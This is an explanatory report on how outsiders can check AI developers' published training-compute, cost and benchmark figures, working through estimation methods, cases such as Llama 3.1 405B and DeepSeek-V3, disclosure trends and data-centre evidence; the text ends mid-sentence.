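# Can AI companies' own compute and capability figures be checked from outside?

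## What AI companies report about their models and what outsiders can see

Companies that build large AI models publish figures on what went into them, such as the amount of computing used in training and its cost, and on what they can do, such as how well they do on tests or how far they speed up the company's own research. The companies usually keep the records behind these figures private, including machine logs, invoices and test transcripts. Outsiders use papers, released models, data centres and financial accounts to try to judge whether the figures could be right.

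### Basic terms

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. In post-training, it learns to answer questions, write code and refuse some requests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across both stages. Its unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations per second.

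A small Italian model shows how training compute is calculated from GPU-hours and chip speed. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technology company Engineering Group used about 250,000 GPU-hours for training. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so 512 chips running for a day make 12,288 GPU-hours. Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert GPU-hours to those of a common chip, such as Nvidia's H100, before adding them up. Engineering Group used an older Nvidia chip, the A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Chips rarely reach their peak because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, averaged 21% in pretraining, or about 65.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Multiplying speed by time for each stage and adding the results gave a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

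Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. The Italian run fell below that range, as did a much larger run by the developer Reflection to pretrain its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's utilisation as 21% when the run was going steadily and 18% averaged over every step, including the slow warm-up after each restart.

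The terms for capability are simpler, but the figures are no easier to compare. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix faults in real software, Beam scored 81.6%. A harness is the software and tools through which a model takes the test. When Reflection tested several models that had not yet had post-training, its own harness required them to write computer commands as plain text in a particular format. One rival model managed this and two others failed, so the results reflect the format as much as the models' skill at programming. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its development. Beam's checkpoint from before post-training scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 81.6% for the finished model, though the harness may account for part of the difference.

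Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before post-training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so a loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

### What companies publish and what others can observe

Leading companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic made a partial exception on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) covers the statement. The 10²⁶ limit includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another user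 replied there that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have exceeded the limit. McCandlish did not name the models that fell below it or give a figure for any of them.

Cost figures often come from multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price. Engineering Group's €500,000 was calculated at €2 an hour and the $5.576 million in the Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) at $2 an hour, so neither figure is an amount that anyone paid.

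Benchmark scores are the most common capability figures. A company may list its own measurements next to numbers copied from competitors. Reflection, for example, uses a dagger to mark scores taken from rivals' official report cards. Two companies have also begun to publish pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI released a series going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve and said that labs rarely share such data.

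How much AI speeds up a company's own research is the hardest of these to see from outside. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. It found that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

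Outsiders can read the technical papers and use the released models. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, they can download and count them. They can photograph data centres and estimate how many chips are inside. They can also read financial accounts, which have become more informative since Anthropic filed to sell shares. The filing shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the figure for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

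Totals like these set only a loose upper limit on what a company can have spent on training, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that even within research and development, the run that produces the released model accounts for less than half of compute spending. The accounts therefore show total spending on chips but almost nothing about any one model.

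### Four causes of a gap

Reconciliation means comparing a company's figure with an outside figure for the same quantity and explaining any gap. It is weaker than verification, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confirming whether a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true.

*BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting one type of language model into another, estimates that a model named LLaDA should have taken about 77,519 GPU-hours to train, assuming 40% utilisation. LLaDA's developers reported 130,000. The two totals would match if utilisation were 23.9%, but *BYOD* notes that this figure is implied by the reported hours, not measured. It is plausible and close to the figures for Beam and EngGPT2, but a mistake in the reported hours could also explain the gap.

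A hypothetical example helps separate the possible reasons why a company's compute figure and an outside estimate differ. Suppose a company called Aldine pretrains a model on 50,000 chips for 1,250 hours, or 62.5 million GPU-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Aldine reports a training compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but an outside analyst estimates 11.25 × 10²⁵, which is 25% higher. If a law applied to models above 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would cover this model under the analyst's estimate but not under Aldine's figure.

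**The two figures count different things.** Aldine counted only pretraining, while the analyst included post-training, which took a further 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither figure is wrong, and Aldine could explain the difference in one sentence about what its figure covers. Real figures often differ in this way. DeepSeek states in its report that its 2.788 million GPU-hours cover the official training of V3 and exclude earlier research and trial runs. The GPU-hour table in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) covers only the runs that led directly to the released model, leaving out tests, retries, discarded runs and experimental branches. Many readers see such figures without these caveats and mistake them for the total compute used to develop the model.

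**Measurement error.** Suppose the company and the analyst both count only pretraining. The analyst knows the chip-hours but assumes 50% utilisation when the true value was 40%, and so estimates 11.25 instead of 9. Such errors can be much larger. Reflection's pretraining run occupied 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into training steps that the final model kept. The rest went to failures, restarts, lost work and 1.7 days in which the company used the machines for something else. An analyst who knew the number of chips and days, and assumed 40% utilisation throughout, would overestimate the computation in the kept steps nearly threefold. The company can also make errors, for instance by losing the logs of one cluster.

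**Selective reporting.** Aldine makes two products from the same pretrained checkpoint. The standard version needs almost no further training, so its total stays at 9 × 10²⁵. The professional version, which most customers use, takes the additional 2.25 × 10²⁵. Aldine publishes an accurate total for the standard version and none for the professional version. Benchmarks give companies more opportunity to report selectively than compute does. If Aldine tests five checkpoints, gets 70, 71, 71, 72 and 76, and publishes the 76, an outsider may later get 71 on the released model, and both scores will be accurate.

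Aldine makes a **false statement** if actual utilisation was 50% and its logs record 11.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it publishes 9 × 10²⁵ to stay below the legal line.

The compute gap, 9 against 11.25, looks the same from outside in all four cases, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart. A definition of what Aldine counted would reveal a difference in scope, and a utilisation log would reveal the analyst's bad assumption. To detect selective reporting, the analyst needs a full list of what Aldine trained and tested, including what it chose not to publish. A false statement is harder still to detect, because a company willing to publish a false total could also supply a false log. The analyst would need records that Aldine does not control or could not have altered unnoticed, and evidence that Aldine knew the total was false.

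### When an outside estimate depends on the company's own inputs

Suppose that, along with the total, Aldine publishes its chip-hours and utilisation. The analyst multiplies these and gets the same total, 9 × 10²⁵, which confirms only that Aldine multiplied correctly. If Aldine left a fifth of its chip-hours out of the log, both figures are a fifth too low and still match.

Estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It disclosed 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power that each type of server draws, which gives the equivalent of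 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gives 1.64 million.

The two results differ by about 6%. This is some evidence for both, since an error in the power figure would go unnoticed only if the spending figure had a matching error. But the power figure is OpenAI's own, and the spending figure presumably also comes from OpenAI's books, so neither was measured independently. The close match is also partly luck. The spending method has a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million, and for the end of 2024 the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000. Epoch AI also had to decide whether OpenAI's gigawatts referred to the computing equipment alone or to the whole facility, including cooling. It chose the equipment partly because the other reading led to a surprisingly low number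 of chips. That choice may well be right, but because Epoch AI's expectations influenced the input, the result is a weaker test of those expectations.

The reliability of an estimate depends on who supplied its inputs as well as how many there are. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The figure did not come from Anthropic, but OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in the comparison, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error.

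Capability figures can also depend on the company's own data. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss in OpenAI's series had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They could fit the lines themselves, but the data points were OpenAI's measurements on text from its own codebase, and outsiders cannot repeat those measurements without that text.

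### Three degrees of access

How much an outsider can check depends on access. An analyst with only public material has papers, financial accounts, photographs and company statements. These are often enough to show that two figures measure different things, and sometimes enough to show that a claim is physically or financially impossible, but they are seldom enough to establish the figures for a single training run.

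Outsiders who can use a model, through a paid service or a download, can rerun the benchmarks. This tests a capability claim directly if they use the same checkpoint and evaluation harness as the company. Access helps much less with checking training compute. Outsiders can count a downloaded model's parameters, but the file doesn't record how much text the developer trained it on or how many runs came before.

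Inside access is permission to examine non-public data or models, or to speak with staff. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An assessor needs this degree of access to look at logs, unpublished test results and the list of abandoned runs, and so begin to separate selective reporting from honest differences. Brundage and colleagues observe that such access usually rests on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose grading audits by how much an auditor must take on trust. They say most third-party assessment today relies on public information and publicly available products.

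### Who relies on the figures

Regulators use training compute to decide which models fall under a rule. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for its duties on systemic risk, and Ciarfaglia and colleagues used their own total to place EngGPT2 below it. That total is about 175 times smaller than the threshold, so no likely error would change the result, but a gap like Aldine's would change it for a model near the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

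Investors use compute figures to judge what a company must spend to keep up. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the share-sale filing. Business customers compare capability claims when they choose a model, and insurers need reliable information about a system before they can price the risk of covering it.

The companies may also come to rely on one another's figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. A lab's own loss measurements would then partly determine when it had to wait, so its competitors would want a way to check them.

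## Calculating training compute from public details

Developers that keep their training records private still often publish a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on or the number of chips used. Outsiders can calculate training compute from these details. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes three methods: counting the operations, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, and working backwards from benchmark scores. If a developer states the total, Epoch AI records that figure.

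### Counting the operations

When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. During training, software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Each training token therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

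Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, so using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18.

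The 6 is a rounded figure. It leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, and that compute grows with the length of the text. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8, so the formula can be about 20% too high or 25% too low even when the developer's numbers are exact. Epoch AI still prefers this method where it has the inputs, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation.

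### Multiplying chips, time and speed

The hardware method is the calculation behind EngGPT2's total:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

OpenAI wrote that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed that the chips worked with 16-bit numbers, at a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30%, which gave a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the total would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

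The number format can affect the estimate more than utilisation does, because chips calculate faster when each number takes up fewer bits. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but did not report the format. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty in training compute at a factor of four.

Analysts can also estimate compute from reported spending. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI took a press report that the French company Mistral had spent under €20 million, assumed a rental price of €1.90 per GPU-hour and 30% utilisation, and estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error in the spending, price or utilisation figure would throw the estimate off by the same factor.

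### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Some developers publish neither token counts nor chip-hours. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several of their models from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it plots the scores of models whose compute is known against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then reads off the compute that matches the other model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks.

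Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* tests this method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method underestimated Llama 3 405B at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the true figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵) and overestimated DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (the true figure is 1.0 × 10²⁴).

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are likely to have large errors because scores rise slowly with compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that scores rose about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. It measured Claude 3 Opus at 48%, with a standard error of 3 points. At that rate, a 3-point difference in score corresponds to a 1.8-fold difference in compute.

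The benchmark method also can't show whether a model's capability matches its compute, because it infers the compute from the benchmark score. Suppose the curve links a score of 62% to 10²⁶ FLOP, and three developers' models each score 62%. The first used 10²⁶ FLOP. The second used a fifth as much but had better data. The third also used a fifth as much, but its training data contained the test questions. The analyst would assign 10²⁶ FLOP to all three, so all three would fit the curve regardless of how much compute they used. Epoch AI therefore tells users of its database to leave such estimates out of any study of benchmarks and compute.

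Comparing a developer's own compute figure with the curve isn't circular, but it is weak evidence of whether the figure is accurate. Sceptics made this comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which beat Llama 3 70B on benchmarks with about half the compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* attributes the difference mainly to a better architecture. With the earlier DeepSeek-V2, an analyst who trusted the curve would have concluded that DeepSeek had hidden more than three-quarters of the model's compute, but more efficient training explains the score just as well.

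Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation for each answer. This excludes most of the leading models released since o1.

### How large a misstatement the intervals would hide

Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An analyst has little reason to object to a company's figure that falls inside the interval. The table shows how far a company could understate its compute and still stay inside.

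| Label | 90% interval | Share of compute hidden if the estimate is exactly right | Largest understatement if the truth is at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 67% | 9 times |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 90% | 100 times |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 97% | 961 times |

A "Confident" estimate of 11.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an interval from 3.75 × 10²⁵ to 33.75 × 10²⁵, so Aldine, the hypothetical company whose figure was 20% below the analyst's, would pass easily. Because the interval starts at a third of the estimate, such an estimate can place a model above a legal threshold only if the estimate is at least three times the threshold.

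Epoch AI's confidence labels are coarse, and some estimates are more reliable than their label suggests. Epoch AI marks a total as "Confident" even when the developer reports it directly. For GPT-4, whose developer disclosed almost nothing, Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculated a separate 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. All of these intervals depend on Epoch AI's judgement about its own inputs, so they could be too narrow if a developer did something that nobody outside had considered.

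### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its largest model of 2024 to allow both direct methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The operation count is 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the report's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. This is unsurprising, since Meta may well have used the same formula.

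The chip-hours come from Meta's model card, a summary sheet published with the model. A copy in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. Dividing the operation count by those chip-hours gives 341 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the two methods agree if utilisation was 34.5%.

Meta reports higher utilisation, at 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% in a stage with much longer texts. At 41%, the reported hours would yield 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 19% more than the count. This is probably because Meta measured utilisation while training was running, whereas the card's hours include time lost to faults. In its log, Meta attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to GPU memory. At a running speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s, the counted FLOP would take 26.3 million hours, which leaves 15% of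 the reported hours for stoppages, repeated work and any later training included in the card. That share is plausible, since Reflection lost 23% of its time when it trained Beam.

The same calculation is less reassuring for the smaller models on the card. Each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70B model's 7.0 million hours imply 25% utilisation and the 8B model's 1.46 million hours imply only 14%. Smaller models should be easier to run efficiently, because they need less communication between chips. A fuller count of operations explains some of the gap. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of models, lists the earlier Llama 3 8B at 9.46 × 10²³ FLOP, 31% more than the simple formula gives. The same increase would raise the 8B model's utilisation to about 18%. The hours may also include work besides the main run, but the card gives only one total per model.

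Epoch AI had the same problem with the original Llama 3 70B. Counting operations gave 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while using 6.4 million GPU-hours at an assumed 43% utilisation gave 9.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is sensible for a database but doesn't explain why the second estimate is 56% higher than the first.

### DeepSeek-V3

For DeepSeek-V3, the operation count is 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The two figures imply 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, almost exactly the same as for Llama.

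The implied utilisation depends on the peak speed, which is harder to determine because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. In January 2025, Epoch AI assumed the chips were the plug-in PCIe type, with an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion FLOP/s, and calculated 23%. DeepSeek later wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that it uses the SXM type, which does this arithmetic as fast as an ordinary H100. That raises the 8-bit peak to about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and lowers the implied utilisation to 17%. Measured against the 16-bit peak, it would be 35%. Since DeepSeek used a mixture of formats, the fairest figure is between the two.

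Seventeen per cent is low but believable. Beam averaged 18%, and Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for H800s in pretraining, because their memory and connections are slower than the H100's. DeepSeek-V3 also has to send each token to eight experts, often on different chips. Epoch AI estimated that one part of this traffic could take more than 11 days over the slower of DeepSeek's two networks, in a run that lasted about 55 days. DeepSeek reduced the delay by sending data while the chips were calculating and by keeping traffic within each server where possible.

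The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported look high by this arithmetic, although critics suspected they were too few for such a good model. If the GPUs had run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the run would have needed only 1.15 million GPU-hours, less than half of what DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI concluded that the low efficiency needed more explanation than the low cost.

### What agreement between the methods proves

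Outsiders can check peak chip speeds in Nvidia's documentation and parameter counts by downloading the two models, which are free. Epoch AI used the dimensions in DeepSeek's released configuration file to count 653 billion parameters in the experts that tokens are sent to, which fits the reported total of 671 billion. The figures for tokens and chip-hours come only from the developers.

The calculation therefore tests a single ratio, the number of tokens processed per chip-hour. If true utilisation could be anywhere from 15% to 43%, each reported input puts a limit on the other:

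| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Reported chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Implied utilisation | 34.5% of 16-bit peak | 17% of 8-bit peak |
| Reported tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Most tokens possible if the hours are right | 19.4 trillion | 37 trillion |
| Most hours possible if the tokens are right | 71 million | 3.1 million |

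If Meta's reported GPU-hours are right, it can't have understated its token count by much, but its GPU-hours could be off by far more. DeepSeek's token count has more room for error than its GPU-hours. If its GPU-hours are right, it could have used more than twice the tokens it reported, but if its token count is right, its GPU-hours are at most about 15% too low.

Agreement between the two numbers is good evidence against a mistake in one of them, such as one caused by a lost log or a misplaced decimal point. But as with Aldine's incomplete log, it doesn't show whether a company changed both numbers together. Nothing suggests that either company did this, and it would take some effort to invent utilisation, faults and hours that fit together as Llama's published figures do.

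### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

People argued much more about DeepSeek's cost figure than about its compute figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks down the $5.576 million as $5.328 million for pretraining, $0.238 million for teaching the model to handle longer texts and $0.01 million for post-training. TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek's real cost and the new AI reasoning paradigm, explained* (2025), a summary of commentary, puts the company's infrastructure costs at $500 million to $1 billion. It calls the $5.576 million incomplete because that figure leaves out research, hardware depreciation and repeated experiments.

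The larger figure is 90 to 180 times the smaller one, yet both could be right. The smaller figure omits staff pay, as well as the earlier research and trial runs that DeepSeek explicitly excluded, and it uses a $2 hourly rate instead of the purchase price of the chips. The larger figure includes equipment that lasts for years and is used for many models.

Other companies' spending gives a rough idea of how much research compute the $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its total spending on research and development compute for V3 would be $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, since those percentages cover all of a company's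 models over a year. Still, it suggests that experiments alone are unlikely to raise the cost from $5.6 million to $500 million, and that most of the difference would have to come from hardware and other costs.

V3's total also leaves out the cost of developing the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason during post-training. That cost is hard to assign to any one model because R1 itself starts from V3's pretrained checkpoint. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a credible price for one training run at an assumed rental rate, but it doesn't cover the full cost of building a competitor to OpenAI.

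### Reinforcement learning

The standard formula fits pretraining, in which a known quantity of text passes through the model. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model generates the text it trains on. It produces many answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The number of tokens is steps × answers per step × average answer length in tokens, and developers rarely publish all three.

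Writing an answer also uses chips less efficiently than reading a text, because the model produces one token at a time and leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls the speed of generating samples a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's 2026 study of research spending gives a utilisation range for reinforcement learning of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. An analyst who knows only the chip-hours could therefore get compute estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

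DeepSeek-R1 shows how this uncertainty affects an estimate, because DeepSeek later disclosed the missing details. When the model was released in January 2025, DeepSeek had not said what its reinforcement learning cost. Epoch AI read about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens from charts in the paper. It took the number of answers per step, 65,536, from DeepSeek's earlier work and named this as its biggest uncertainty. It also used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 6, because DeepSeek's form of attention adds computation when the model generates text. Epoch AI estimated that the main phase took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million. It also used $1 million as its estimate for all the training R1 needed beyond V3, and thought this figure equally likely to be too high or too low.

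DeepSeek disclosed the compute used to train R1 in an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released with its publication in *Nature*. The main phase used 512 H800 GPUs for 198 hours, and a later phase used the same chips for 80 hours. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, this was the first disclosure of R1's training cost, which is in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

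| | Epoch AI, January 2025 | DeepSeek's later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 | 128 times too high |
| Steps in the main phase | 8,000 | 10,400 | 23% too low |
| Length of the main phase | 7 to 8 days | 8¼ days | slightly too low |
| Cost beyond V3 | $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 times too high |

The cost estimate was fairly close only because two large errors partly cancelled out. Putting the disclosed numbers of steps and answers into Epoch AI's formula, with the same average answer length, gives about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the main phase, roughly a hundredth of the original estimate. Later answers were longer, so this is probably too low, but even if the true average was three times as long, the original estimate would be about 30 times too high. Epoch AI also overestimated utilisation by assuming the same efficiency as in pretraining. It dismissed much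 lower values as unrealistic, but the disclosed chip-hours imply around 1% of the 8-bit peak, or about 3% if answers were three times as long.

This is one case, and it compares an outside estimate with the company's own later figure, which nobody outside the company has checked against the machine logs. It is still a reason for caution about the intervals, because the cost error would fall just outside a "Confident" interval and well inside a "Likely" one, while the FLOP error would be at or beyond the edge of a "Speculative" one.

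Training R1 with reinforcement learning added only about 5% to V3's chip-hours, but reinforcement learning's share has been growing elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From late 2024, developers found that extra post-training could replace a large amount of pretraining. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Counting only pretraining operations misses a growing part of the work in such models. Some developers also leave that work out of their own figures. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, compares models by the standard formula but leaves out its own model's reinforcement learning. It warns that the stages counted differ from model to model.

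### Synthetic data and teacher models

Many developers train a small model on text or predictions from a larger "teacher" model. The small model's own compute is easy to count, but producing that material and training the teacher also took compute. *Scaling with Collapse* calculates all three for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The small model's own pretraining comes to 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the teacher's computation on the training text raises the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and adding the teacher's own training, with Gemma 3 27B as the teacher, raises it to 5.80 × 10²⁴. The last total is 4.3 times the first, a larger difference than Epoch AI's "Confident" interval allows for.

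Which of the three totals to use depends on the purpose. The smallest measures the compute needed to repeat the last step when the teacher already exists, and the largest measures the compute needed to start from nothing. But counting the teacher in full for every model it helped to train would count the same computation many times. Epoch AI gives no number for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and notes that its training implicitly includes that of its larger teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ruled out this ambiguity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by stating that its training had involved no larger or more expensive model.

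### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can estimate training compute for almost any open model, but for few of the leading closed ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 models with downloadable parameters had a compute estimate, while 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including every closed model released in 2026. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so these proportions don't describe the whole industry.

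Open developers rarely give a full account of their compute either. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked documents for 41 open releases or groups of releases against 24 requirements on pretraining. Only two met the requirement for the compute of the final training run. Some others gave GPU-hours or a total without explaining the method or which stages the figure covered. This is consistent with Costa's result, because 37 of the 41 gave the size of their training data, which is enough for the formula when the parameter count is known.

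Disclosure also shrinks more often than it grows from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases 24 times and found a lower score in 11 cases and a higher one in six. DeepSeek scored 6 out of a possible 24 for three releases, then 5, 4 and 3. Even OLMo, whose developers publish their data and code, lost credit for disclosing final training compute between its second and third versions. The calculation for DeepSeek-V3 may therefore be harder to repeat for its successors.

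Epoch AI's published figures for leading closed models are mostly from 2025. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. It gives no number for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok-3 was the first model it put above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to its *Model counts*. In mid-2026, it still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

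These numbers differ greatly in quality. Epoch AI labels the Grok-3 estimate "High-precision", but it relies partly on statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, so its precision depends on whether those statements are accurate. Epoch AI labels the GPT-4.5 figure "Low-precision". In a later article, it used $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the listed figure.

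Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a rough check of the benchmark method. Epoch AI estimates from its benchmark scores that training it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $51 million at the same price and utilisation. Amodei put the cost at "a few $10M's", so the estimate is compatible with his remark, though towards the high end. Anthropic later said that outsiders generally overestimate its training compute, which also suggests the estimate may be high.

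## Data centres, chips, electricity and company accounts as evidence

The token counts and chip-hours behind most compute estimates come from the developers. Large training runs also leave evidence that developers have less control over. They need buildings that satellites can photograph, electricity that passes through substations, and chips that appear in a manufacturer's sales. Outsiders use this evidence to estimate a company's total computing capacity, which limits how much compute it could have used to train any one model.

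### Estimating a site's power from its cooling

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres describes how its analysts find sites through news reports, local permits and satellite images. They recognise a modern AI data centre by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation. Companies usually need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the generators' combined output suggests how much power the site draws at its peak. This estimate is becoming less reliable because more of the largest sites now have backup power far below their peak demand.

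Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analysts then calculate:

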